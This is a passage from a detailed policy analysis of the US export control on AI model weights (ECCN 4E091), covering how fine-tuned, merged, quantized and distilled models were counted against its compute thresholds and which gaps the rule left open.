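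The ChatBIT researchers reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using the tool. In another paper, researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta called any use by the Chinese military unauthorized, but it had little means of enforcing the terms once the weights were public.

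Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, called the ChatBIT paper the first substantial evidence that Chinese military experts were systematically trying to exploit open models. The paper is weaker evidence that they gained much. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president with an obvious interest in the matter, noted that ChatBIT's training data contained only 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for a language model.

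ChatBIT also provides little evidence about the exemption itself. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered Llama 2 13B even without an exemption for published weights. Meta trained the model's 13 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, which by the rule's formula comes to roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a six-hundredth of the threshold.

The concern is more serious for larger models. NTIA warned that open weights could let rival countries obtain capable models without the chip investment that US export controls try to prevent. Rivals can also run the models on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used. But NTIA could not say how much open weights added to rivals' military research, and it noted that hostile states had also used closed models, including ChatGPT, in cyber operations.

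*The Open Weight Paradox* overstates the case when it argues that the exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic", because closed models above both 10^26 operations and the floor would still have needed a license. But the rule did nothing to stop a developer from publishing the weights of its best model.

Defenders of the exemption reply that a limit on American publication would not have kept open models out of rivals' hands. Chinese developers publish strong models too, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and BIS expected foreign developers to keep offering increasingly powerful ones. Meta's Nick Clegg argued, as Fortune (2024) reported, that China's open models would become the global standard if the United States held back. He made this case just after the ChatBIT story, while Meta was opening Llama to US military contractors. NTIA similarly expected that access to American open models might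 lead developing countries to rely less on those of US rivals. These arguments are persuasive when foreign models are about as good, but much weaker for an American model far ahead of every foreign one.

Open weights also let universities and nonprofits study a model's internal workings, and outside auditors test its developer's safety claims, to an extent that closed models don't. NTIA credited Llama 2 with enabling research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers, but cautioned that such benefits must be weighed against the potential for misuse as models improve. Much of this research could continue under a restriction that applied only above 10^26 operations, but outsiders would lose the chance to examine the most capable models directly.

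A constitutional argument also supports the exemption, though BIS did not mention it when it explained the exemption. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to stop people from publishing, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which require permission in advance. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the EAR's license requirement for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court decided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government's interest in what the code does can still justify regulation.

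Weights are a harder case than source code, which people write for other people to read. Weights are produced by a training run, and nobody can read ideas directly from a file of a trillion numbers. Supporters of open models can answer that researchers study weights and share them as part of their scientific work. Even if a court accepted only part of this argument, the government would find it easier to defend a ban on privately sending weights to a foreign army than a requirement to get permission before posting them online.

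## When did a model built on published weights come under control?

A published model was not controlled, whatever its size. But if a company trained it further and kept the new weights private, the result was a closed model, which could need a license. Under Note 1 to ECCN 4E091, the derived model stayed uncontrolled unless the additional training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the floor in Note 2, whichever was higher. The floor was the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

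The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it made the allowance because people who use open-weight models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes, and a "relatively small amount" of extra training should not bring the resulting model under control. BIS did not explain why it drew the line at 25 percent.

### The test as a formula

The test uses three numbers:

- *A* is the number of operations in the additional training.
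- *B* is the number of operations that went into the published base model.
- *N* is the count in Note 2. (It has nothing to do with the *N* in the formula 6*ND*, which is a number of weights.)

The limit on additional training is the larger of two figures:

limit = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25*N*)

If *A* is within the limit, the derived model is free, however large its base. If *A* is over the limit, the model loses this exemption but does not automatically come under control. ECCN 4E091 covers only models that took at least 10^26 operations, and Note 2 exempts any model that took fewer than *N*. A derived closed model was therefore controlled only if all of these were true:

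1. *A* + *B* ≥ 10^26
2. *A* + *B* ≥ *N*
3. *A* > limit

Perkins Coie tells clients that a derived model is subject to control once its additional training passes the limit, but this leaves out the first two conditions. If a company took a base model trained with 10^25 operations and added 5 × 10^25, the additional training would be twice the fixed limit. ECCN 4E091 still would not cover the model, because its total would be only 6 × 10^25.

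The total includes *B* because the technical notes define "operations" as those used for pre-training "and any subsequent training", with no exception for pre-training done by someone else who published the weights. BIS evidently could have written such an exception, because the notes do leave out the operations used to train a model with published weights when a developer trains on that model's outputs.

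The allowance in Note 1 is another reason to count the base model's operations, *B*. If only the additional training, *A*, counted, the allowance would have no effect. A model with *A* up to 2.5 × 10^25 would be below the 10^26 threshold anyway, and a model with *A* up to a quarter of *N* would be below *N* and exempt under Note 2.

The test can be simplified because 2.5 × 10^25 is a quarter of 10^26. An ordinary closed model came under control at *M*, the larger of 10^26 and *N*. A derived model was controlled if its total training compute was at least *M* and its additional training used more than a quarter of *M*.

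### Conflicting versions of the limit

Anyone who read about the limit in early 2025 could have come away with the wrong number. BIS printed two versions in the same issue of the Federal Register, and law firms added more:

| Source | Fixed number | Percentage | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 in ECCN 4E091 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25 | The operations "defined in Note 2" |
| BIS's explanation of the rule | 2 × 10^25 | 25 | The operations "defined in Note 2" |
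| ArentFox Schiff | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25 | Operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model |
| Perkins Coie | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25 | Total training operations |
| WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) | 10^25 | 10 | Training operations |

The correct fixed number is 2.5 × 10^25. It appears in the amendment to part 774, which is the regulation itself, while 2 × 10^25 appears only in the explanation on page 4555 and is probably a typo. The larger number also fits the rest of the entry, because it makes the fixed number and the percentage equal when *N* is 10^26, exactly where Note 2 begins to matter. With 2 × 10^25, they would be equal at 8 × 10^25, a figure with no significance elsewhere in the rule.

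The difference affects only a narrow range of models. For example, if a base model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then trained with another 2.2 × 10^25, the resulting model is not controlled under the regulation but is controlled under the explanation, assuming that *N* is low enough for the fixed number to apply in both.

WilmerHale's version is much stricter, and the published rule does not support it. The entry's ten percent figure is in the technical note on data generated by other models, so the firm may have confused the two provisions. A client who relied on WilmerHale's version might have applied for unnecessary licenses.

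The disagreement about the percentage is harder to dismiss. ECCN 4E091 has one numbered list headed "Technical Notes" and another headed "Notes", and each has an item 2. Note 1 refers to the operations "defined in Note 2". Strictly, *Technical* Note 2 defines operations, and it includes everything used in pre-training and later training, which would support Perkins Coie's version. But Note 1 omits the word "Technical", and BIS uses "Note 2" in its explanation to mean the exemption for weaker closed models. The better reading is that the percentage applies to *N*.

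ArentFox Schiff's version is closer to this reading, but it uses the number of operations actually spent on the best published model instead of the number needed to match it. These numbers can differ widely. Suppose the developer of the best published model spent 5 × 10^26 operations on it, when efficient published methods would have needed only 2 × 10^26. Another company then adds 10^26 operations and does not publish the resulting weights. Under the better reading, the limit is 5 × 10^25, so the new model is controlled. The limit is 1.25 × 10^26 under ArentFox Schiff's version and 25 percent of 6 × 10^26, or 1.5 × 10^26, under Perkins Coie's, so the model would not be controlled under either.

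### Worked cases

These cases use the regulation's fixed number and apply the percentage to *N*:

| Derived closed model | *B* | *A* | *N* | Total | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's light fine-tune | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^26 | Just over 3 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^25 | Free under Note 1 |
| Large base, moderate training | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 or less | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Free under Note 1 |
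| Smaller base, heavy training | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 10^26 or less | 1.08 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Controlled |
| The same model with a higher *N* | 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.08 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Free under Note 2 |
| Very large base, moderate training | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Free under Note 1 |
| Very large base, heavier training | 1.9 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Controlled |

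The hospital starts with a published model that has a trillion weights and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of medical notes adds 6 × 10^21 operations. Without Note 1, the hospital's private version would count as a closed model at three times the threshold, almost entirely because of the training behind the published model. Under Note 1, the hospital's own training is so far below the limit that nobody needs to know *N*.

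If a published model had been trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, a company could train it with 2 × 10^25 more, taking the total past 10^26, without bringing the derived model under control. A company that trained its own closed model from scratch with the same total, 1.1 × 10^26 operations, would have needed a license to export it. The rule treated the two models differently because more than four-fifths of the derived model's training had gone into weights that anyone could download.

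The company that adds 7 × 10^25 to a base of 3.8 × 10^25 gets no such benefit. It did most of the training itself, and BIS treated its model like one trained from scratch. This is also the first result in the table to change as *N* rises above 10^26. The model is no longer controlled once *N* passes its total of 1.08 × 10^26. That change comes from Note 2 alone, because 7 × 10^25 is still far over the percentage limit in Note 1.

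The percentage in Note 1 gives a higher limit than the fixed number whenever *N* exceeds 10^26, but it changes the outcome only when the base model is large. If the base took less than three-quarters of *N* to train, a company that adds no more than 25 percent of *N* ends up with a total below *N*, and Note 2 exempts the model anyway. With *N* at 2 × 10^26, the base of 1.9 × 10^26 is large enough for the percentage to matter. Adding 4 × 10^25 brings the total to 2.3 × 10^26, which is above *N*, so Note 2 does not exempt the model. The addition also exceeds the fixed number, but the model is not controlled because the addition is less than 25 percent of *N*, or 5 × 10^25.

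### When did the allowance matter?

The same reasoning applies while *N* is 10^26 or less. A company could add training to a base until the total reached 10^26, even without Note 1. The allowance gave it extra room only if the base had already used more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations:

| Base model | Additional training before control |
|---|---|
| 10^25 | Just under 9 × 10^25 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Just under 6.2 × 10^25 |
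| 7.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

In January 2025 there was probably no published base that large. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time, which puts those models at about 5 × 10^25. BIS believed that the best published models had used less. If both were right, the allowance at first exempted only models that were already below the threshold. BIS wrote it for the larger published models it expected later.

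By then *N* might also have risen, which would have raised the allowance. But Note 2 does not rule out *N* falling when a better model is published that can be matched with less compute, and the allowance would then shrink. If *N* fell from 3 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations, the allowance would fall from 7.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. An existing model that a company had made by adding 6 × 10^25 operations of training to a large published model could then come under control.

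A company that stayed within the fixed threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 operations could classify its model by counting its own training operations, without waiting for officials to estimate *N*. Above that threshold, it might need BIS's guidance or a formal classification request. ArentFox Schiff recommended the request to any client that struggled to compare its own model with the best open one.

Note 1 worked the same way for companies abroad. The new foreign direct product rule applied only to weights that ECCN 4E091 covered, so a Brazilian company that stayed within the limit could send its fine-tuned weights to Argentina without US permission, even if it had trained them on American chips.

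### Data that a model generates

Additional training is harder to count when a model generated the training data, because the operations used to generate that data may also count under the ten percent provision. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers.

In the earlier example, a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations received 2 × 10^25 operations of additional training. If all the additional training used text that the model itself had generated, the provision applies, because that training is about 18 percent of the total. The rule counts three times as many operations for training on a token as for running it forward through the model. If the model generated each token once and trained on it once, generation therefore adds about 0.67 × 10^25 operations. This raises the additional training to about 2.67 × 10^25, which is over the limit, so a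 model that would otherwise have been uncontrolled is controlled.

Data from someone else's closed model could have a much larger effect. If a company fine-tunes the same base with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, all on the unpublished outputs of a closed teacher that took 2 × 10^26 to train, the share is about 14 percent. The teacher's training then counts toward the total, which passes 3 × 10^26. Whether that training also counts as "additional" under Note 1 is less certain. The company could argue that nobody applied the teacher's training to the published weights. BIS could answer that the technical notes define operations for the whole entry, including Note 1. BIS has the better textual argument, and its reading would put the model far over the limit.

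A lighter fine-tune that used 10^24 operations to train on the teacher's outputs would not come under control, because that training would be about one percent of the total. This assumes that the ten percent threshold refers to all the model's training, including the base's, as the definition of operations suggests. If it referred only to the additional training, even a tiny fine-tune on a closed model's outputs could come under control.

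### Several companies in a row

Note 1 describes a published model and one model derived from it, but models are often fine-tuned more than once. A software company might adapt a published model for medicine and sell the closed weights to a hospital, which then trains them further on its own records. ECCN 4E091 does not mention successive fine-tunes, and it could apply to them in at least three ways.

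The table assumes that the published base took 10^26 operations and that *N* is also 10^26, so the limit is 2.5 × 10^25:

| Way of counting | Company adds 2 × 10^25, hospital adds 10^25 | Company and hospital each add 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| Each one's training separately | Free | Free |
| All training since publication | Controlled | Free |
| Allowance only for training applied directly to published weights | Controlled | Controlled |

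Counting all training since publication makes the most sense. The hospital's model is still "derived from" the published one in the ordinary sense, and the definition of operations includes any later training, whoever does it. If each company's training were counted separately, a chain of companies could add any amount of training in steps of 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

BIS's explanation gives the strictest approach some support because it refers to additional operations "applied to" published parameters, and the hospital applied its training to the software company's private weights. But the strictest approach would deny the allowance to a hospital that had done almost no training, only because it bought an adapted model instead of adapting one itself. That result is hard to reconcile with BIS's wish to protect beneficial fine-tuning.

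Even with the sensible approach, the hospital would need to know how much training the software company had done. Note 1 did not require a seller to pass on that number. A careful buyer would have had to ask for it in the contract. (If the software company published its weights before the hospital began, the count might start again, which opens a way around the limit.)

### Merged models

Developers can also combine models without training them. The simplest way is to average the corresponding weights of two models with the same architecture, usually fine-tunes of the same base. This takes very little computation, but the merged model can combine skills from both original models.

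Suppose two companies each add 2 × 10^25 operations of training to the same published base model, which was trained with 9 × 10^25. Neither resulting model is controlled. If one company obtains the other's weights and merges them with its own, the merged model depends on both rounds of training. Counting the base once, *A* is 4 × 10^25 and the total is 1.3 × 10^26, so the merged model is controlled. The company could object that the merge involved no training and that *A* should stay at 2 × 10^25. BIS did not address this point, but adding the two rounds fits the definition better because both helped to produce the weights.

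Merging published models with each other would not bring the result under control in either case. Two published models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each might yield a total of 1.2 × 10^26, but merging them would involve no additional training.

If someone merged a published model with a controlled closed one, BIS would almost certainly have counted the closed model's training as additional training. Otherwise, an exporter could read the rule literally, claim that the merged model was derived from a published model with no additional training, and so undo the control with a few minutes of averaging.

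### Bases with unknown histories

A developer can publish weights without disclosing how many operations it took to train them. This does not matter to a company whose additional training uses no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, because the derived model is not controlled whatever the size of *B*.

Above that limit, the result can depend on *B*. The published file shows how many weights a model has, but not how much data it trained on. If a base has 400 billion weights, all used at every step, and outsiders estimate that it trained on between 10 and 30 trillion tokens, *B* is between 2.4 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25. A company that adds 4 × 10^25 has a total between 6.4 × 10^25 and 1.12 × 10^26, so it cannot tell whether it has passed 10^26.

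The base model's developer may also have trained it on the outputs of a closed model, and the official count could then be much higher than the formula gives. Note 1 did not provide a default figure or protect a company that had made a reasonable estimate. The company could ask BIS to classify the model, but BIS might not have known the base model's training history either.

If a base model's license kept it from counting as published, a possibility WilmerHale also notes, Note 1 would not protect any model built on it. A light fine-tune of a base trained with more than 10^26 operations could then come under control, unless Note 2 exempted it.

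### Was the limit generous or tight?

The limit was extremely generous for the users BIS had in mind. The hospital that fine-tunes a trillion-weight model on a billion tokens uses about one four-thousandth of the fixed number, and a hundred chips, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, could finish the job in about 17 hours. To reach the limit, the hospital would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens, which would take ten thousand such chips about 29 days.

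The fixed number was also large compared with the computation used to train whole models. If Perkins Coie's estimate was right, it was about half the total used to train the most advanced models of the time. It was two and a half times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for an entire model. BIS called this a relatively small amount, which is true only in comparison with the models the agency expected next.

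The limit could still have been tight for a company that specialized in substantial retraining. Adapting a trillion-weight model to a group of languages with 5 trillion tokens of new text would take 3 × 10^25 operations. If the base model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations to train and *N* was low, the result would have been controlled. BIS wrote that leading developers were scaling up their training severalfold each year, so 2.5 × 10^25 operations might soon have been an ordinary amount for a second round of training. The limit would have risen only if published models improved enough to push *N* above 10^26. A company over the limit could have offered the model through an API, used License Exception AIA for eligible recipients or published the weights.

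The argument for a generous limit is that a light fine-tune gives an adversary little that it could not produce itself from the public base model, so there is not much reason to steal the hospital's version. This argument is weaker near the top of the allowance. A country that cannot get ten thousand advanced chips cannot easily repeat a month of training on them, and might well want to steal the result. BIS also could not be sure that the result would be weaker than the closed models it controlled. Anyone who improved the best published model would have a model better than any published one, and Note 1 could leave that model uncontrolled even when Note 2 did not.

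How much extra training improves a model depends on how the operations are used. Adding 25 percent more general text would probably improve a model only modestly, but the same number of operations spent on reinforcement learning could teach it to solve problems that the base model could not. A laboratory with rare, private biological data might give a published model a dangerous new ability with very little training. An adversary without the data could not reproduce that ability, but the laboratory's model would be well within the limit because the rule did not count the work of collecting and curating data.

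## Did controlled weights stay controlled after fine-tuning or quantization?

A fine-tuned copy of a controlled model was also controlled. A quantized copy almost certainly was too, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said so explicitly only for weights produced outside the United States. Note 1's allowance for limited extra training did not cover these copies, because it applied only to models built on published weights.

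### Why more training could not free a model

Fine-tuning adds to a model's operation count and nothing lowers that count, so a copy of a model over the threshold is also over the threshold. This is true no matter who does the fine-tuning or how much it changes the model's behavior.

Suppose two hospitals lightly fine-tune equally large models on the same medical notes. One starts with a published model, and the other with a controlled model that a developer supplied privately. Only the first hospital can send its version abroad without a license, even though both did the same work. The difference makes sense given BIS's aims, because someone who stole the second hospital's file would get a closed model that nobody can download.

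A controlled model could still become uncontrolled if its developer published it, or if the floor in Note 2 (the number of operations needed to match the best published model) rose above the model's training total. Fine-tuning could only turn an uncontrolled model into a controlled one. With a floor of 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 is exempt, but a copy trained with another 2 × 10^25 is not. A customer could therefore make a model controlled without realizing it, if the developer had not disclosed how close the original was to the floor.

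### Weights produced abroad on US-controlled chips

The foreign direct product rule for weights, in section 734.9(l) of the EAR, applied US law to models that had never been in the United States. Weights came under it if they met these conditions:

1. ECCN 4E091 covers them.
2. A plant outside the United States produced them.
3. The plant, or a major component of it, is subject to the EAR and falls under one of nine listed entries for advanced chips, servers and related equipment.

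There was also a destination test, but every location in the world met it.

The chips could be made outside the United States. An older foreign direct product rule already covered advanced chips that foreign factories made with certain US technology, and BIS extended it to every destination in the same January 2025 rule. A model trained in India on chips made in Taiwan with that technology could therefore fall under US jurisdiction.

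Companies from the listed destinations could often have relied on License Exception AIA, but the rule would have been much harsher on companies from unlisted countries. An Indian company that trained a large enough closed model in Mumbai on such chips would have needed a US license to give the weights even to another Indian company, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

BIS argued that weights produced abroad with US technology were as dangerous in the wrong hands as weights produced in the US. It also believed that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that publishing the weights would lift the control, and argues that this gave countries in the rule's middle group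 a reason to turn to open models.

### Finishing the training on other hardware

Without a further provision, a developer might have avoided the foreign direct product rule by training a model on US-controlled chips, fine-tuning it briefly on older or foreign ones, and arguing that the second set of machines had produced the final weights. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing capacity, but according to Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026), fine-tuning can often be done on modest systems within days or even hours.

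Controlled weights stayed controlled after fine-tuning or quantization under a note to section 734.9(l). The note extends the rule to foreign-produced items that someone has "further trained or modified" after the initial training, including by fine-tuning, quantization or "other techniques". In its explanation of the rule, on page 4555 of the Federal Register, BIS concluded that using uncontrolled equipment for the further training would not affect whether the weights were subject to the EAR.

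BIS must have meant the note to apply only to foreign-produced models that were already controlled, because its explanation refers to further training of "a foreign-produced 4E091 item". But the note is badly worded. Read literally, it would extend ECCN 4E091 to any foreign-produced item that someone has trained further, including a fine-tuned model of any size.

That reading is harder to apply when a model is trained partly on US-controlled chips and partly on uncontrolled ones. Suppose a foreign company trains a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations on controlled chips, then adds 2 × 10^25 on uncontrolled ones, so the model passes 10^26 only after the switch. The company could argue that the controlled chips never produced anything covered by ECCN 4E091. BIS could reply that those chips performed most of the operations and were a major component of the plant that produced the finished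 model, wherever the plant's parts were located. Neither the regulation nor BIS's explanation resolves this question.

Section 734.9(l) set no minimum share of training that had to be done on US-controlled chips. If a company did nearly all the training on uncontrolled hardware and only a short fine-tune on US-controlled chips abroad, the fine-tuned version would therefore appear to come under US law, but the version from before the fine-tune would not.

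The note may also leave a gap for American models modified abroad, since it mentions only foreign-produced items. If a German company had received a controlled US model under License Exception AIA and fine-tuned it on old chips, the result would probably still have been subject to the EAR, which apply to US-origin items wherever they are. The EAR also cover some foreign technology that incorporates US technology, depending on how much of its value is American, and nearly all the value of a lightly fine-tuned model would come from the US original.

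### The separate limit for vetted data centers

BIS also used the 25 percent figure in its conditions for vetted data-center operators (paragraph 7 of supplement no. 10 to part 748). These operators could not train a controlled model outside the listed destinations, even in part, without BIS's authorization. They also could not rent out computing power for such training to companies headquartered elsewhere. But they could fine-tune an existing controlled model, as long as this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original.

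This limit is easy to confuse with the one in Note 1, but it did a different job:

| | Note 1 | Data-center condition |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Published | Closed and controlled |
| 25 percent of what | The floor in Note 2, on the better reading | The original model's training operations |
| Fixed alternative | 2.5 × 10^25 operations, if higher | None |
| Effect of staying within the limit | The new weights need no license | The operator may do the fine-tuning, but the new weights stay controlled |
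| Effect of exceeding it | The new weights may be controlled | The operator needs BIS's authorization |

Note 1 determined whether a file was controlled. Paragraph 7 set out what work an operator could do in its data centers. It let operators adapt models for customers around the world while keeping the main training runs in places BIS trusted.

Since a controlled model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, the data-center limit was never below 2.5 × 10^25, the same as the fixed number in Note 1. The limit was much higher for larger models. For example, an operator could fine-tune a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations using another 10^26, which was itself the threshold for controlling a model.

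When BIS wrote the rule, ordinary fine-tuning used far less than a quarter of the original training computation. A diagram in the Institute for Law & AI's *Simplified AI Compute Lifecycle* (2025) attributes about 99 percent of development computation to pre-training and about 1 percent to later enhancement. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos examined three families of fine-tuned language models and found that fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the training computation in every case. They also found that fine-tuning improved a model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the initial training computation. They therefore recommended that a different US rule, a reporting requirement for large models, count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent.

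By that measure, a limit of 25 percent let operators do more than adapt a model to a customer's needs. The measure is rough, though, because the three model families predate developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, and an average gain of 2 percent can include a much larger gain on a narrow task.

Paragraph 7 did not define fine-tuning or explain how to count several rounds of it. The word "original" suggests that the operations in all rounds combined could not exceed 25 percent of those used to train the first model. If each new version could serve as the original for the next round, four rounds at the limit would multiply total training operations by 1.25^4, or about 2.4, and the limit would do little to restrict further training.

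Oddly, the condition could also restrict further training more for models just below the threshold than for models that had reached it. An operator in Brazil could add 2.5 × 10^25 operations to a closed model that already had 10^26. But if the model had only 9.5 × 10^25 and no exemption applied, adding even 10^25 would mean training a controlled model "in part" in Brazil. The allowance would not apply because the starting model was not yet controlled.

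Paragraph 8 let vetted operators store controlled weights outside the listed destinations only in secure facilities owned or operated by a company from a listed destination. An American cloud company could therefore have fine-tuned a controlled model in São Paulo, but a Brazilian operator could not have kept the weights in its own data center there without further permission.

A Brazilian hospital could still have had a controlled model fine-tuned for its needs without receiving the weights. It would send its data to the operator and then query the fine-tuned model. The security conditions in paragraph 15 mention that a customer might fine-tune a model through an API.

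### Copies that someone has compressed, combined or edited

Most other modifications require having the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study by Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists compressing and combining models among the uses that are impossible without them. Controlling the original file therefore limited who could make these modified models, but a company that held the file lawfully still had to know how to treat the models it made from it.

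The table assumes a closed original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, no exemption, and copies that remain private:

| Copy | Was it controlled? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 4 bits | Yes | Stated for foreign-produced weights; a strong inference for American ones |
| Pruned | Yes | "Other techniques" covers foreign-produced weights; a strong inference for American ones |
| Merged with a smaller model | Almost certainly | Inference |
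| Adapter stored in a separate file | Probably | Inference, and open to dispute |
| Dangerous knowledge removed by further training | Yes | Follows directly from the definition of operations |

An exporter could argue that ECCN 4E091 doesn't cover a 4-bit copy of a controlled model, because the entry defines parameters as values "learned during training" and a program calculated the copy's rounded numbers after training. The exporter could add that BIS mentioned quantization only in the foreign direct product rule and so must have left it out of ECCN 4E091 on purpose.

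Neither argument is convincing. The note on quantization explains what counts as a foreign-produced item "specified in ECCN 4E091", and it would be strange for the same entry to cover a 4-bit copy made in France but not one made in California. Quantizing a model also leaves its training history unchanged, and a 4-bit copy is easier to steal because the file is smaller.

A short definition of derivatives would have removed the doubt. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included one. As Pistillo and Villalobos describe it, a "covered model derivative" could be an unmodified copy, a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, or a copy combined with other software. A 4-bit copy would have fallen within the second category.

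Pruning deletes the weights that contribute least to a model's answers, or sets them to zero. The surviving weights are still values learned during training, so a pruned copy fits the definition even better than a quantized one. Pruning also doesn't lower the operation count, because the 6*ND* formula estimates the work that training took. A trillion-weight model trained on 40 trillion tokens took 2.4 × 10^26 operations by that formula, and the figure stays the same if someone later prunes the model to 400 billion weights. Recalculating from the smaller number of weights would wrongly give 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

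The sensible way to treat a merge that includes a controlled model is to count the training behind both models, counting any shared training only once, as with merges of models built on published weights. BIS adopted a similar principle for models that generate training data, writing that no operation should count twice. BIS set no minimum for the controlled model's share of a merge, so even a merge in which that model had very little influence could have needed a license.

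*The adapter.* Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additional numbers. Suppose one part of a model is a grid *W* of 10,000 by 10,000 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all 100 million of them. LoRA instead trains two narrow grids, *B* with 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* with 16 rows and 10,000 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized grid of changes, so the adapted model uses

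*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The two grids together hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many as *W*. Training them takes roughly four operations per original weight for each token, instead of the six in ordinary fine-tuning, because the program doesn't have to calculate changes to *W*. A developer can then add *BA* to the original weights, which produces a normal fine-tuned copy that is clearly controlled, or keep *A* and *B* in a separate file, called an adapter, which is useless without the original model.

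One could argue against controlling a separate adapter because its own training may have taken only about 10^21 operations and a thief could do nothing with it alone. However, the wording of ECCN 4E091 supports an argument for control. It covers parameters "for" a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, and the adapter consists of learned values that belong to such a model.

The stricter reading is also preferable for a practical reason, which is that it closes a loophole. Suppose a company trains a published model beyond the limit in Note 1 but stores all the changes in an adapter. If adapters were uncontrolled, the company could send the adapter to anyone, and the recipient could download the published base model and rebuild the controlled one. BIS never addressed adapters, but it probably would not have accepted this.

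A developer might train a model to lose its knowledge of how to make pathogens before sending it abroad. This training would add to the operation count, and ECCN 4E091 had no exception for training that made a model safer. If the developer edited or deleted particular weights instead, whether the copy stayed controlled would depend on the same inference as for the pruned copy.

### Copies that were weaker than the original

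Heavy quantization or careless pruning can make a model much worse, but the degraded copy could remain controlled. Read literally, ECCN 4E091 would have required a license even for a copy that could no longer write a coherent sentence, because the test was based on the number of operations used to train the model, not on what the copy could do.

Note 2 did not solve this problem, because its text also compared operations. If a developer compressed a model until it performed worse than the best published one, the compressed copy would have become exempt only under BIS's looser explanation of the note.

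A little further training can often restore some of the abilities that compression or deliberate removal seemed to have eliminated. If every weakened copy had been exempt from control, an exporter could have degraded a model just enough to qualify on benchmarks and left the recipient to repair it. A rule based on operations avoids that problem and spares officials from testing every compressed version of every model.

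The rule burdened developers whose weaker copies were harmless, such as a heavily compressed version meant to run on a customer's own computer. They could argue this in a license application, because BIS wrote that it would consider the model's performance along with the destination and the recipient's security. But if the customer was headquartered outside the listed destinations, they would still have had to overcome a presumption of denial.

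## What ways around the weight control did the rule leave open?

Someone could get some of a controlled model's abilities without handling its weights by using distillation, which means training a student model on the controlled model's outputs. The student has its own weights, and the AI Diffusion rule left foreign customers free to query controlled models through an API. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) foresaw part of this problem, and it also foresaw that foreign companies might train models on rented American chips. It deliberately left open a third way around the control, publication.

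### What the rule did about distillation

Under a technical note to ECCN 4E091, a closed teacher model's training operations counted toward the student model's total if more than ten percent of the student's training used the teacher's unpublished outputs. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently realized that a developer could keep a model's count low by doing the compute-heavy training on a larger model first. The provision would have worked best on a developer that distilled its own controlled model into a smaller one, because that developer knew how many operations the teacher's training had taken.

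An outsider with API accounts could easily keep the share of training operations spent on a closed model's answers below ten percent. Suppose a company trains a student with a trillion weights, using 5 × 10^25 operations in all. If 400 billion of the training tokens come from a closed teacher, training on them takes 2.4 × 10^24 operations, or about 5 percent of the total. The teacher's operations then don't count toward the threshold, and the student's own operations reach only half of it. The company would need more than 800 billion tokens of the teacher's answers to pass ten percent. The 400 billion figure is the high estimate of what three Chinese companies together took from Anthropic's Claude models, if Anthropic's accusations are right.

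The note also applied only to unpublished data. If someone posted a teacher's answers online as a free public dataset, any developer could train on them without counting the teacher's operations. Similarly, a company could distill a closed model into a student and publish the student's weights. Developers who then trained on the student's outputs would count only the operations that generated those outputs.

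Using several teachers might have worked too. Suppose a student gets 8 percent of its training from each of three unrelated closed models. The note's first test is whether a "single" model passes ten percent, and none does. The next provision covers data from multiple models, but its text leaves unclear whether BIS would add their shares together and count the teacher with the most operations.

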